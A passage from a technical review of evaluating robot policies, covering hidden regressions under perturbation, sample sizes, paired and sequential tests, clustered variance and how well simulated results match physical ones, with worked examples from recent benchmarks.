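| FastWAM | 96.6% | 70.7% | Camera position, 44.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 85.3% | Camera position, 70.6% |

The policy with the lowest nominal rate has the highest robust average, and the one with the highest nominal rate comes fifth of six under perturbation. Wang and colleagues calculated a rank correlation of −0.37 between the two columns, but with only six policies, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, so it is not evidence that better nominal performance makes a policy less robust. The nominal rates also span just 1.6 points, and some of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. A nominal rate near 97% is therefore almost no help in predicting which policy will still work well when the camera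 is moved.

The robust average, by contrast, identifies the best all-round policy. π0.5 came first with new starting poses, backgrounds and layouts, and second to Cosmos Policy, by at most 3.2 points, with new camera positions, lighting and image noise. An operator who chose π0.5 based on its average alone would have made a good choice for any mix of these six families.

The average is less useful further down the table. FastWAM is last overall but second with new starting poses, at 72.0%, almost 34 points ahead of GR00T-N1.7. An operator who couldn't run π0.5, perhaps because it was the slowest of the six to respond, would need the results for each condition to choose among the rest.

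### Changes behind a survival rate near 100%

When nearly every trial succeeds, the success rate isn't very informative about an update. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) retrained a walking policy for the four-legged Unitree Go2 to keep its leg motors from overheating. During training, they penalised the temperature that the hottest motors would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. With 5 kg on its back, the physical robot shut down from heat after 19 minutes under the old policy, but walked for 174 minutes under the new one before its battery ran out.

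The researchers then checked in simulation whether the cooler gait made the robot perform worse on difficult ground. They tested 25 saved versions of each policy on five terrains at maximum difficulty and with three payloads, running 100 trials for every combination. The robot counted as surviving if it neither flipped over nor hit its body on anything, and the survival rate was at least 99.7% for every training method.

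At most about 112 of each method's 37,500 trials failed, which limits how much the average can hide. Even if all those failures had happened on one terrain with one payload, the survival rate for that combination would still have been about 95.5%, so a robot couldn't have become bad at climbing stairs without lowering the average further.

The robot could become less accurate, however. With the new policy, its error in reaching the expected endpoint on uphill slopes was 20.2% smaller, but its error in following the commanded velocity on stairs was 18% to 19% larger. The survival rate doesn't show this regression on stairs. The percentage alone makes the regression sound worse than it is, because the error grew by only 0.02 to 0.03 m/s at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. Few operators would give up hours of extra walking to avoid that.

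Ségas and colleagues also used the results by terrain to decide how strongly to penalise heat. A stronger penalty lowered the hottest predicted temperature with a 5 kg load from 72 °C to 67 °C. The survival results gave no reason to reject it, but velocity error increased on stairs, rough ground and downhill slopes, so they kept the weaker penalty.

### Program edits with a perfect test score

A similar ceiling appears when an AI model writes a robot's control program and revises it after each round of tests. *MARGIN* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied such programs on 80 perturbed LIBERO tasks. The programs are not learned policies, but comparing an old version with a new one poses the same problem. For 78 of the tasks, the selected program succeeded in all 15 development trials. Those 78 programs still accounted for 53 of the 73 failures in 4,000 trials on new starting scenes.

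If a program and its revision both succeed in 15 out of 15 trials, they get the same score, even if the revision does worse in other scenes. Duan and colleagues therefore let their system run both programs on the same additional scenes and keep the old one if the edit broke more scenes than it fixed. They report that these paired trials exposed hidden regressions and improved the decisions about which edits to accept.

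The rule still uses a net count, so it can hide regressions as an average does, though on a smaller scale. An edit would pass if it fixed four scenes with a badly placed mug but broke three with a half-open drawer. Listing the broken scenes would let a developer see that all three involve a half-open drawer.

The accepted edits did no visible damage in the published results. The success rate on new scenes rose from 94.0% to 94.8% in the first round of edits and from 97.5% to 97.7% in the second. Across eight groups of tasks, divided by suite and type of perturbation, the mean stayed at 98.2%, and no group lost more than 0.4 points, or about two trials in 500.

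Among programs that passed every development trial, the number of steps each trial took was more informative than the success rate about which would fail on new scenes. Every program had a limit of 1,000 control steps. One program with a perfect development score finished its slowest trial only ten steps before the limit, and it then failed 5 of 30 trials on new scenes. Another with a perfect score and plenty of steps left failed none. Among 72 programs with perfect scores, those that had come within 25% of the limit failed 4.0% of new trials, compared with 1.35% for the others. The ratio between these failure rates is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 8, but a similar pattern appeared on a second set of 90 tasks.

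### Slower and jerkier successes

A success rate is itself an average over trials that can differ greatly in quality. In one trial with a changed camera angle, recorded in *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate. The trial counts as a success, just like one in which the arm never drops the bowl.

Higham and colleagues measured how three VLAs moved during successful trials on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. They recorded the duration of each trial, the total opening and closing of the gripper, the length of the arm's path, and the arm's jerk, which is how quickly its acceleration changes. High jerk puts more stress on the joints. For each task, they compared the average over perturbed trials with the average over nominal ones, then took the median change across the ten tasks in a suite.

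| Policy, suite and perturbation | Success, nominal | Success, perturbed | Duration | Jerk of the hand | Gripper movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Spatial, camera position | 98.8% | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +37.8% |
| VLANeXt, Spatial, camera position | 99.2% | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +2.5% |
| π0.5, Spatial, background | 98.8% | 97.1% | +10.3% | −1.6% | +26.4% |
| π0.5, Long, background | 94.6% | 96.9% | −0.3% | +8.2% | +1.7% |
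| π0.5, Object, image noise | 99.4% | 95.6% | +3.3% | +12.8% | −4.5% |

π0.5 and VLANeXt, another recent VLA, had almost the same success rate on the Spatial suite with new camera positions. But π0.5's successful trials became much slower and jerkier, and its gripper opened and closed far more often, while VLANeXt's successful trials barely changed. This difference, which the success rates don't show, would give an operator a reason to prefer VLANeXt for work beside people or on an arm with worn joints.

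The results for new backgrounds are closer to a hidden regression, although they compare one policy under two conditions rather than two versions of the policy. On the Spatial suite, π0.5's success rate fell by less than 2 points, but its successful trials took 10.3% longer. An arm that much slower completes about 9% fewer jobs an hour. On the Long suite, the policy's success rate rose by 2.3 points, but its movements became jerkier.

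Measuring only successful trials introduces a bias. Changing the camera position caused about 30% of π0.5's Spatial trials to fail, and the trials that still succeeded may have been the easier ones. If the failed trials would also have been the slowest, the table understates how much the camera change disrupted the policy's movements. Higham and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why successful trials sometimes became more alike under perturbation. A policy that normally recovers from a bad grasp may stop recovering, leaving only clean attempts in the sample. This bias can hardly explain the slower trials with new backgrounds, where 97.1% still succeeded. Comparing the same starting scenes before and after a change, and keeping only those where both trials succeed, would largely remove the bias.

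Success rates still partly reflect how a robot moves. Across 63 combinations of policy, suite and perturbation, Higham and colleagues found that larger losses of success tended to go with larger changes in gripper movement, duration and jerk, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.56. Path length changed little under perturbation, and its correlation with lost success was weak or absent. Under lighting perturbations, both success and movement usually stayed close to normal, so the success rate would have been an adequate summary. Duration is the easiest measure to add, since the software that runs a trial already counts its steps.

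## How many trials a per-condition claim needs

Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies on putting an energy bar on a wooden tray. They ran each policy 20 times, twice from each of ten starting arrangements, without telling the evaluator which policy was running. The first succeeded 13 times and the second 14. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 24 percentage points in favour of the first policy to 34 in favour of the second, so these success rates don't show which policy is better at the task.

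The two policies did fail differently. In six of the first policy's seven failures, the robot missed the bar or dropped it. With the second policy, it picked up the bar in all 20 trials, but in six of them it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Six failed grasps against none would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, but that figure is less reliable if someone chose this difference after watching the trials because it was the most striking.

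Splitting the results by starting arrangement leaves two trials per policy in each group. From one arrangement, the first policy succeeded twice and the second failed twice. If the two policies were equally good from that arrangement, two successes in four trials would still both go to the same policy one time in three. Breakdowns by perturbation family have the same problem. Spreading a fixed number of trials over more rows makes every row noisier and makes it more likely that one of them looks bad by luck.

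### Fifty trials per family

Suppose an evaluator tests the invented update from the first section with 50 trials per family and policy. On friction, successes fall from 40 to 31, or from 80% to 62%. The standard error of the difference between two independent success rates is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

which is 8.9 points here. The fall of 18 points is about 2.0 standard errors (z ≈ 2.0), and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time (p ≈ 0.04). By the usual 5% standard, that is a significant regression.

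But the evaluator tested four families. If nothing had changed in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With seven families it is 30%, and with eleven it is 43%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each family then needs p < 0.0125, and the friction result is no longer significant. Holm's method, which Cui and colleagues used for LIBERO-RIG, relaxes the threshold for each further result, but only once the smallest p-value has passed, and here it fails. With 200 trials per family and the same success rates, z is about 4 for friction, which puts its p-value well below the corrected threshold.

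Success rates in single rows are also less certain than they look. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports 17 successes in 20 physical trials, with a 95% interval from 64.0% to 94.8%. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of 83.2%, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues ran only 10 trials per task, which gives a margin of error of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. They recommend at least 100 trials per task for claims about single tasks.

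*SuperSuit* also reports the best of three saved versions of each policy, and warns that this biases the rates upward. If all three versions truly succeed 80% of the time and each gets 20 trials, the highest measured rate would average about 87%. An update that performs no differently would then seem about 7 points worse than the published figure, so a fair comparison needs new trials of the old policy as well as the update.

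### When a breakdown needs fewer trials than an average

Whether testing the average takes fewer trials than testing each family separately depends on how the loss is spread. Suppose the success rate falls from 80% to 62% in the friction family and stays at 80% in the other three. The average falls by only 4.5 points, and an 80% chance of detecting that drop takes about 1,300 trials per policy. Testing each family separately, with the correction for four tests, takes about 140 trials per family, or 550 in all. The friction estimate is noisier than the average, but its drop is four times as large.

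If all four families fall by 4.5 points, detecting the fall in the average still takes about 1,300 trials, while detecting it in any given family would take about 1,900 trials in that family, or 7,600 for all four. The average is therefore better for detecting a general decline, but per-family results are better when the decline is concentrated. An evaluator can test both the average and the individual families on the same trials.

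### The sample-size formula, and what it means in hours

For a fall from p₁ to p₂, the number of trials per policy is roughly

n = (z_α + z_β)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where z_α sets the rate of false alarms and z_β the chance of catching a real fall. For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% then takes about 290 trials per policy, or about 410 with the correction for four families. *Physical AI* gives 356 for telling 60% from 70%, a little more than 290 because outcomes vary most near 50%. Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number.

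An operator often wants a different assurance, that the update did no serious harm. The absence of a significant fall doesn't provide it, since a test with five trials would hardly ever find one. The evaluator has to choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest fall that would be acceptable, and then show that the true fall is smaller. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which applies such tests outside robotics, stresses that the margin must be fixed before anyone sees the data. If both policies really succeed 80% of the time, showing that a fall is under 5 points takes

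n = (z_α + z_β)² · 2p(1 − p)/m²

trials per policy, where m is the margin. That is about 790 with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a policy that fell by the full 5 points, and about 1,000 with the stricter 2.5% risk that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses.

Suppose a physical trial takes two minutes, including resetting the scene and scoring the result.

| Claim | Trials per policy and family | Robot time for one family | Robot time for four families |
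|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 80% to 70% | 290 | 19 hours | 77 hours |
| The same, corrected for four families | 410 | 27 hours | 109 hours |
| Show that a fall is under 5 points | 790 | 53 hours | 211 hours |

The last figure is more than five working weeks for one robot and one update. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that most physical tests of robot arms use 10 to 60 trials. With 50 trials per policy and a starting success rate of 80%, an evaluator has a good chance of detecting a drop only if it is about 25 percentage points or more.

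The evaluator can use fewer trials by screening first and then re-testing, as for a worst-case claim. The evaluator runs 50 trials per policy in every family and flags any family where the new policy has at least four fewer successes. This rule would flag a family with an 18-point fall about 89% of the time, and an unchanged family about 19% of the time. Each flagged family then gets 200 new trials per policy, and only the new trials count towards the verdict. If friction is the only family flagged, the whole test takes 800 trials instead of the 1,600 needed to run 200 everywhere. The re-test can confirm or rule out a fall in a flagged family, but 50 trials are too few to show that performance held in an unflagged one.

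The larger numbers of trials are affordable in simulation. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) reports that a simulated evaluation takes 4.4 GPU-hours and costs $3.50. But in five of its 200 scenes, the simulator recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that never moved would have scored 2.5%. Running more trials narrows the interval around the measured success rate but doesn't remove this kind of error.

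### A margin can hide a regression too

Cui and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to determine which severity levels in LIBERO-RIG are harmless, with a margin of 5% of the nominal success rate. At level 1, the average success rate over eight policies and all families was 98.1% of the nominal rate, with an interval from 97.8% to 98.4%, so level 1 passed. Level 2 failed because its average was only 90.7% of the nominal rate.

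The verdict on level 1 applies only to the average. At level 1 for camera position, Cui and colleagues moved the scene camera by just 5° and changed its distance by 5%, and X-VLA's success rate on LIBERO-Object fell from 97.8% to 37.6%. A claim about a family therefore needs a margin for that family.

### Same starting states for both policies

Running both policies from the same starting states removes some of the noise that easy and hard starts add to a comparison. McNemar's test then uses only the pairs of trials whose outcomes disagree. If b pairs are harmed (the old policy succeeds and the new one fails) and c are rescued (the reverse), the exact version is

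p = 2 Σ C(b + c, i)/2^(b + c)

summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c. It is the chance that a fair coin, tossed b + c times, would come out at least as lopsided. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses this version for physical trials when fewer than 25 pairs disagree, and an approximation above that.

In the friction example, harmed pairs must outnumber rescued ones by nine. If the split is 10 to 1, p is 0.012, and the regression is significant even at the corrected threshold with only 50 trials per policy. If the split is 15 to 6, about what two unrelated policies would produce, p is 0.08. Pairing therefore saves more trials when the policies agree more often. Detecting a 10-point fall takes about 300 pairs if the policies disagree on 38% of them, 235 at 30% and 120 at 15%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 pairs for a 20-point difference, which corresponds to disagreement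 on about 29% of pairs.

Two runs of the same robot policy can give different outcomes, so even an update that changes little may often disagree with its predecessor. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports that 28% of paired outcomes differed between two runs of the same policy. In another case, an unedited policy picked up the butter in 14 of 16 trials, but in only 8 of 16 when rerun with the same seeds. All six trials that differed went from success to failure, so McNemar's test gives p = 0.031. By the usual 0.05 threshold, this 37.5-point drop would count as a significant regression, even though the policy had not changed. Running the old policy twice before testing the new one would reveal this noise and give the disagreement rate needed to plan the test.

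In a paired comparison, both policies must also start each pair of trials from the same state. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recommends recording the starting state that the simulator loaded, since trials with the same number can begin from different states. In its invented example of 40 pairs, the difference is 15 points (p = 0.109) with correct matching and 40 points (p = 0.00003) with wrong matching. Re-matching the same 80 outcomes couldn't change the difference between the two success rates, so a change from 15 to 40 points would require the policies to have run from different states.

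Evaluators cannot pair trials exactly on a physical robot, but they can come close. Kress-Gazit and colleagues laid a picture of the original scene over the live camera image to put objects back in place. They also advise alternating the policies within one session, so that daylight and wear affect both equally. *Mulligan* (2026) mixed the starting states into one list, ran the policies under anonymous labels, and used only pairs from the same session in its paired tests.

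### Paired outcomes when the scene changes mid-trial

The same method can compare two conditions instead of two policies. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran 8,000 pairs of simulated trials for each of fourteen policies. One trial in each pair runs undisturbed. The other repeats exactly the same actions until the hand approaches an object, and then something changes. For example, the target moves, the camera shifts or an obstacle appears. Each of the eight kinds of change has 1,000 pairs.

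| Policy | Kept | Harmed | Rescued | Failed both | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed | Absolute drop | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 5,091 | 1,336 | 264 | 1,309 | 80.3% | 66.9% | 13.4 | 20.8% |
| π0.5 | 4,998 | 1,376 | 261 | 1,365 | 79.7% | 65.7% | 13.9 | 21.6% |
| DiT4DiT | 3,006 | 2,205 | 147 | 2,642 | 65.1% | 39.4% | 25.7 | 42.3% |
| SmolVLA | 916 | 1,170 | 287 | 5,627 | 26.1% | 15.0% | 11.0 | 56.1% |

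SmolVLA's success rate fell by 11.0 percentage points, the smallest drop of the fourteen policies, but it lost 56.1% of its undisturbed successes, the largest share of any policy. Its success rate had little room to fall because it failed both with and without the disturbance in 5,627 pairs of trials. Some of the 1,170 pairs in which it failed only with the disturbance may have been due to chance, like the rerun with the butter. If chance accounts for as many of these pairs as there were pairs in which it succeeded only with the disturbance, SmolVLA still lost 42% of its undisturbed successes, compared with 17% for MolmoAct2.

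This floor effect is stronger in individual rows. In one group of undisturbed trials, from a benchmark that moves the objects, SmolVLA succeeded only 0.4% of the time, so disturbances could lower its success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. A row like that should be marked "undetermined", however many trials it has.

MolmoAct2's outcomes disagreed in 20% of pairs, and without pairing, the same precision would have required about twice as many trials. Zhang and colleagues also offer a short version with 800 pairs, whose overall rates and drops stay within 2.4 points of the full test. It has only 100 pairs for each kind of change, which gives an interval of about ±9 points if 20% of pairs disagree. They keep the full set for detailed comparisons.

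### Why 500 episodes over ten tasks are not 500 independent trials

Each LIBERO-RIG condition has 500 trials, 50 on each of ten tasks. Trials on one task tend to succeed or fail together, because the task itself is easy or hard. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, separate the two sources of noise for randomly assembled shelf scenes, and the same formula works for tasks:

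Var = (σ² + B/J)/K

K is the number of tasks or scenes, J is the number of trials on each, σ is the spread of true success rates across the tasks or scenes, and B is the average variance of a single trial within a task or scene.

Suppose a policy is tested 50 times on each of ten tasks, and its true success rate is 95% on five of them and 65% on the other five, for an average of 80%. Treating the 500 trials as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 points. Accounting for the variation between tasks gives 5.0 points, about the same as 63 independent trials would give. Unlimited trials on the same ten tasks would reduce the standard error only to 4.7 points, while running ten trials on each of 50 such tasks would reduce it to 2.7.

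Cui and colleagues measured the effect on their own data. For the 168,000 trials at severity level 3, treating trials as independent gives an interval from 76.5% to 76.9%. Resampling whole tasks gives an interval about twelve times as wide, from 74.2% to 78.9%. By this estimate, the 168,000 trials give about as much precision as 1,200 independent ones.

The right interval depends on the claim. An operator whose robot will do exactly those ten tasks can fairly use the narrow interval, because differences between tasks add no uncertainty. For predicting how the policy will do on similar tasks, the wide interval is the right one, though even it may be too narrow with only ten tasks.

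Comparing two policies on the same tasks avoids much of the problem, because a hard task lowers both scores. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) found a failure rate 0.47 points lower than the baseline's on LIBERO. The interval for this difference was 0.12 to 0.82 when resampling starting scenes and only about a third wider, 0.07 to 0.98, when resampling whole tasks. Task difficulty cancels out completely only if each task is equally hard for both policies, as Gläßer and colleagues assume. If the new policy fails on two tasks and improves on eight, that variation stays in the comparison.

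Consistency across tasks can therefore matter more than the size of a difference. In LIBERO-RIG at level 3, camera orientation and control rate differ by 19 points in average success, but the tests don't separate them because the gap varies enormously between policies and suites. The tests do separate wrong movement strength from noise in the reported hand position, which differ by only 2.3 points, because that gap is nearly always small and in the same direction.

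### Stopping early and giving partial credit

If a new policy falls over on nearly every oily floor, nobody needs 400 trials to find out. But an evaluator who checks an ordinary p-value after every trial and stops as soon as it dips below 0.05 will raise far too many false alarms. Sequential tests allow for the checking. Snyder and colleagues built one that keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. To test for a regression, each pair of trials updates it by

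X_new = X_old · (1 + ξ(r_old − r_new))

where r_old and r_new are the two policies' scores, from 0 to 1, and ξ sets how strongly each pair counts. If the new policy is no worse, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop and report a regression as soon as it does.

With ξ fixed at 0.5, each pair in which only the old policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row take X past the threshold of 20. Correcting for four families raises the threshold to 80, which requires eleven pairs in a row. The actual method adjusts ξ as results come in, using only earlier trials.

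Scores can also give partial credit, such as 0.8 for completing four of five steps. *SHAPE* (2026) shows that the variance of such a score is at most μ(1 − μ), the variance of a pass-or-fail score with the same average μ, because x² is at most x for any x between 0 and 1. Snyder and colleagues applied both kinds of score to the physical trials from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, which had 50 trials per policy on each task. The table gives the number of trials per policy before the test separated the two policies, using the most efficient test for pass-or-fail scores and their own test for partial credit.

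| Task | Pass or fail | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Set up breakfast | 15 | 12 |
| Clear counter | 23 | 16 |
| Cut apple | undecided after 50 | 29 |
| Clean litter | undecided after 50 | 36 |
| Bike rotor | undecided after 50 | undecided after 50 |

Partial credit let the test reach a decision on four tasks instead of two and cut the total from 376 trials to 286, out of 500. The size of the savings depends on how large a fixed test the method is compared with. In simulation, the method used 598 of 2,000 trials, but one task needed only 10 of its 200 trials per policy, so a smaller fixed test would also have saved many trials. A sequential test saves the fewest trials when the policies perform similarly, which is when an operator most needs help.

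Partial credit also changes what a score measures. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' policies flipped a pancake in all 23 trials but completed the task in only 4. A score that rewards the flip would rate this policy highly even though it usually failed the task. If an update makes the robot drop things at the last step, partial credit makes the regression look smaller. Evaluators should choose the scoring rule before testing and publish the pass rate next to the score. If testing of a family stops early, the family also needs an interval designed for early stopping, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out, because an ordinary one would be too narrow.

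### Borrowing strength from other families

Another way to save trials is to let the families inform each other. *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2025) describes models that treat groups as related, so that a group with little data draws on the rest. In the simplest version, the estimate for a family is a compromise between its own change and the average change:

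estimate = w · (own change) + (1 − w) · (average change), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the family's own result, and τ is how much the true changes vary between families.

This can make a real regression harder to find. With 50 trials per family, the invented update's changes of −18, +4, +6 and +12 give an estimated τ of about 10.6 points, and the estimate for friction becomes −10 instead of −18. The model attributes part of the fall to chance because the other families improved. This prevents a false alarm if that part was chance, but hides nearly half of the fall if all of it was real. With 200 trials per family, the estimate is −16, so the problem mostly goes away. Four families are also very few for estimating τ. The raw counts should stay in the report whatever model the evaluator adds.

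Shared information is safer for choosing the next test than for reaching a verdict. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) models results across tasks and policies, then picks the trials expected to give the most information for the effort, including the effort of rearranging the scene. An evaluator could use such a model to choose which floor to lay next and still judge each family by its own trials.

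### A filled-in report

Here is how the invented update would look with 200 independent trials per family and policy and a margin of 5 points set in advance. Each interval has a confidence level of 98.75%, so that all four family intervals contain their true values at least 95% of the time. A family has regressed if its whole interval lies below −5, and held if the whole interval lies above −5. Otherwise the result is undetermined.

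| Family | Old policy | New policy | Change, points | Interval | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 160/200 | 124/200 | −18 | −29.1 to −6.9 | −5 | Regressed |
| Slope | 160/200 | 168/200 | +4 | −5.6 to +13.6 | −5 | Undetermined |
| Payload | 160/200 | 172/200 | +6 | −3.4 to +15.4 | −5 | Held |
| Lighting | 160/200 | 184/200 | +12 | +3.5 to +20.5 | −5 | Held |
| Mean | 640/800 | 648/800 | +1 | −3.8 to +5.8 | −5 | Held |

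The slope row is undetermined, even though the new policy did better there, because a drop of slightly more than 5 points is still possible. If the evaluator had started both policies from the same states and they had disagreed on 15% of pairs, the slope interval would have run from −2.8 to +10.8 and the row would have been marked "held". With 50 trials per family, all four families, including friction, would have been undetermined.

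## Whether simulated conditions match physical ones

The 1,600 trials used for the filled-in report would take about 53 hours on a physical robot. Morgan et al. can simulate 200 trials for every task-perturbation pair in under half a day. Most success rates for single perturbation families therefore come from simulators, and an operator has to decide how far to trust them for a physical robot.

### Success rates, policy rankings and factor rankings

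A simulator might give the right success rate, put policies in the right order, or put perturbation families in the right order of harm. It can do one of these without the others. Suppose policy p succeeds at a rate r(p, k) on a physical robot under family k, and the simulator is off by an amount b(k) that depends only on the family. The simulated rate is then

s(p, k) = r(p, k) + b(k)

Comparing policies A and B within one family cancels the error:

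s(A, k) − s(B, k) = r(A, k) − r(B, k)

Comparing families j and k for one policy does not:

s(A, j) − s(A, k) = r(A, j) − r(A, k) + b(j) − b(k)

A simulated oil patch depends on the simulator's model of contact, and a simulated dim room depends on its model of light, so there is no reason to expect their errors to be equal. If the oil test is 30 points too easy and the lighting test is accurate, a policy that physically succeeds in 40% of trials on oil and 60% in dim light will score 70% on oil and 60% in dim light in simulation. The simulator would still rank policies correctly within each condition, but an engineer relying on its scores would work on dim light first, even though the policy fails more often on oil.

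A simulator can reveal a hidden regression in an updated policy even when its success rates are wrong, because the old and new policies are in the same family and the simulator's error can cancel when they are compared. The error doesn't cancel if it differs between the policies, for example because one of them learned to exploit quirks of that simulator.

In *FabricBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots that handle cloth, the policy π0.5 lifted a piece of silk in 98% of simulated trials but only 70% of physical ones. Across six tasks, it averaged 77% in simulation and 60% in physical trials. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order of difficulty in both settings, with a rank correlation of 0.94. However, with only 20 physical trials per task, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.26 to 0.99.

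*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring agreement by the difference in success rates, the divergence between simulated and physical movements, and mean maximum rank violation, which measures wrong rankings. To calculate the rank violation for a set of tasks or policies, an evaluator finds every pair that the simulation puts in the wrong order. The evaluator then gives each item the largest gap in physical performance among its wrongly ordered pairs, or zero if it has none, and averages over all items. In *FabricBench*, the only wrongly ordered pair is lifting silk and packing a snack, which differ by 15 points on the robot, so the violation is (15 + 15)/6, or 5 points. The 2025 paper reports no results. It covers variation in object placement, number of objects, textures, lighting and camera position, but not friction or payload.

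Simulated and physical tests can rank policies in nearly the same order. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between its simulated picking results and those of 752 physical picking tasks from RoboArena. Precise contact is harder to simulate. In *X2Real* (2026), simulated and physical success rates for one policy had a correlation of 0.96 across general tasks, but only 0.74 once three precision tasks were included. The policy could make up for the simulator's errors in the general tasks by retrying, whereas even small errors harmed performance in the precision tasks. Similar success rates can also come from different behaviour. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of physical trials and 80% of simulated ones, but it did so in different ways, which comparing its movements could reveal.

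### The Colosseum's 3D-printed tasks

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to compare simulated and physical results factor by factor. The benchmark has 20 simulated table-top tasks and 14 factors. Six of the factors are the colour, texture and size of the object the robot handles and of the object that receives it. The others are table colour, table texture, background texture, light colour, distractor objects, camera position, friction and mass.

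The physical tests recreated four tasks with 3D-printed copies of the simulated objects: fitting a piece onto a square peg, sliding a block to a target, scooping with a spatula and setting up chess pieces. The tests varied the size, colour and texture of the printed objects, changed the table mats and wallpaper, moved the camera to two new positions and added a colour-changing spotlight. Each condition had three runs of ten trials.

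Overall, the simulated and physical results had an R² of 0.614, so a straight line fitted to predict one set from the other accounts for about 61% of the variation. R² was lower, between 0.46 and 0.52, for the handled object's colour, table texture and camera position, and higher, between 0.74 and 0.94, for seven other factors, including lighting, distractors and table colour.

These R² values are weaker evidence about individual factors than they appear. Each is calculated from at most twelve data points, one per task and run. If the peg task is hard both in simulation and on the physical robot, and the block task is easy in both, R² will be high whether or not a new table colour lowers success equally in the two settings. R² can also be modest when the average drop in success is similar. Table texture had one of the lower R² values, although the average success rates under it differed by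 less than 5 percentage points.

Pumacay and colleagues also compared two policies that were trained differently, one on five physical demonstrations per task and the other on simulated data, so some of the disagreement may come from training. Their physical set-ups didn't vary friction or mass. In simulation, friction ranged only from 0.75 to 1.0, far higher than the 0.38 of Wu and colleagues' stair tiles.

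### Comparisons since 2025

Morgan et al. repeated the exercise for *Colosseum V2* with one policy design, five tasks and seven conditions. They ran 20 physical trials for each of the 35 combinations, 700 in all. The R² for success rates was 0.49, and the best-fitting line was

simulated rate = 0.86 × physical rate + 15.1

On this line, a physical rate of 80% corresponds to 84% in simulation, and 20% corresponds to 32%. The simulator overestimated the rate most where the robot did worst, so a 60-point drop in the physical rate would appear as a drop of about 52 points in simulation.

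Dividing each rate by its nominal rate brought the two sets closer, to an average difference of 12.3 points. Morgan et al. conclude that simulation preserves the relative effects of perturbations well. That seems fair for distinguishing a factor that halves success from one that barely affects it, but an error of 12 points is too large to rank two factors that lower success by 10 and 15 points. Some of the error is due to chance, since a 50% rate from 20 trials has a standard error of 11 points.

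In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, with nearly 800 pairs of simulated and physical trials covering three VLAs, seven tasks and five perturbations. They built a simulated version of their laboratory and adjusted the simulated arm until it moved like the real one. They replayed three recorded physical movements in simulation and tuned 14 parameters for joint friction and motor inertia to minimise the difference in joint angles.

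One study scored policies in simulation and on physical robots, giving partial credit for steps such as reaching, grasping and lifting. Simulated and physical scores correlated strongly, both overall and under each perturbation separately. Most of the scores were also close to equal, which a correlation alone doesn't guarantee. This is good evidence for trusting that simulator's comparisons of policies under the perturbations tested. Establishing which perturbation does the most harm would require comparing the average drops in score, because a strong correlation within each perturbation doesn't show how the perturbations rank.

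*MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies in matched cluttered and cabinet scenes, with 30 simulated and 30 physical trials in each of twelve combinations of policy, scene and condition. The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for success without a safety violation. But the paper warns that simulation predicts which policy is safer, not how unsafe each policy is. An operator could use such a simulator to choose between policies, but would need physical trials to set a limit on accidents.

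None of these studies compares simulated and physical success at several known friction coefficients, slopes or payloads. The closest evidence comes from RoboGauge's motion-capture check and the tests that RoboStress's makers ran on physical arms. The condition families that matter most for a robot on a wet ramp therefore have the least physical validation.

### RoboSnap's six physical perturbations

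Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSNAP*, tested two policies on hardware, both versions of π0.5, under each condition separately. One policy learned from 30 physical demonstrations per task, and the other also learned from simulated demonstrations. The team put objects back in fixed starting positions before each trial, then changed one thing at a time. They ran 30 trials per condition on each of ten tasks, so each rate below averages 300 trials. The full comparison took 4,200 trials, or 140 hours at two minutes each.

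| Condition | What changed | Physical data only | With simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nothing | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| Starting pose | Arm began from another fixed pose | 5.7% | 23.3% |
| Camera | Moved to another fixed viewpoint | 13.3% | 31.7% |
| Object position | Shifted by about 10 cm | 16.7% | 33.0% |
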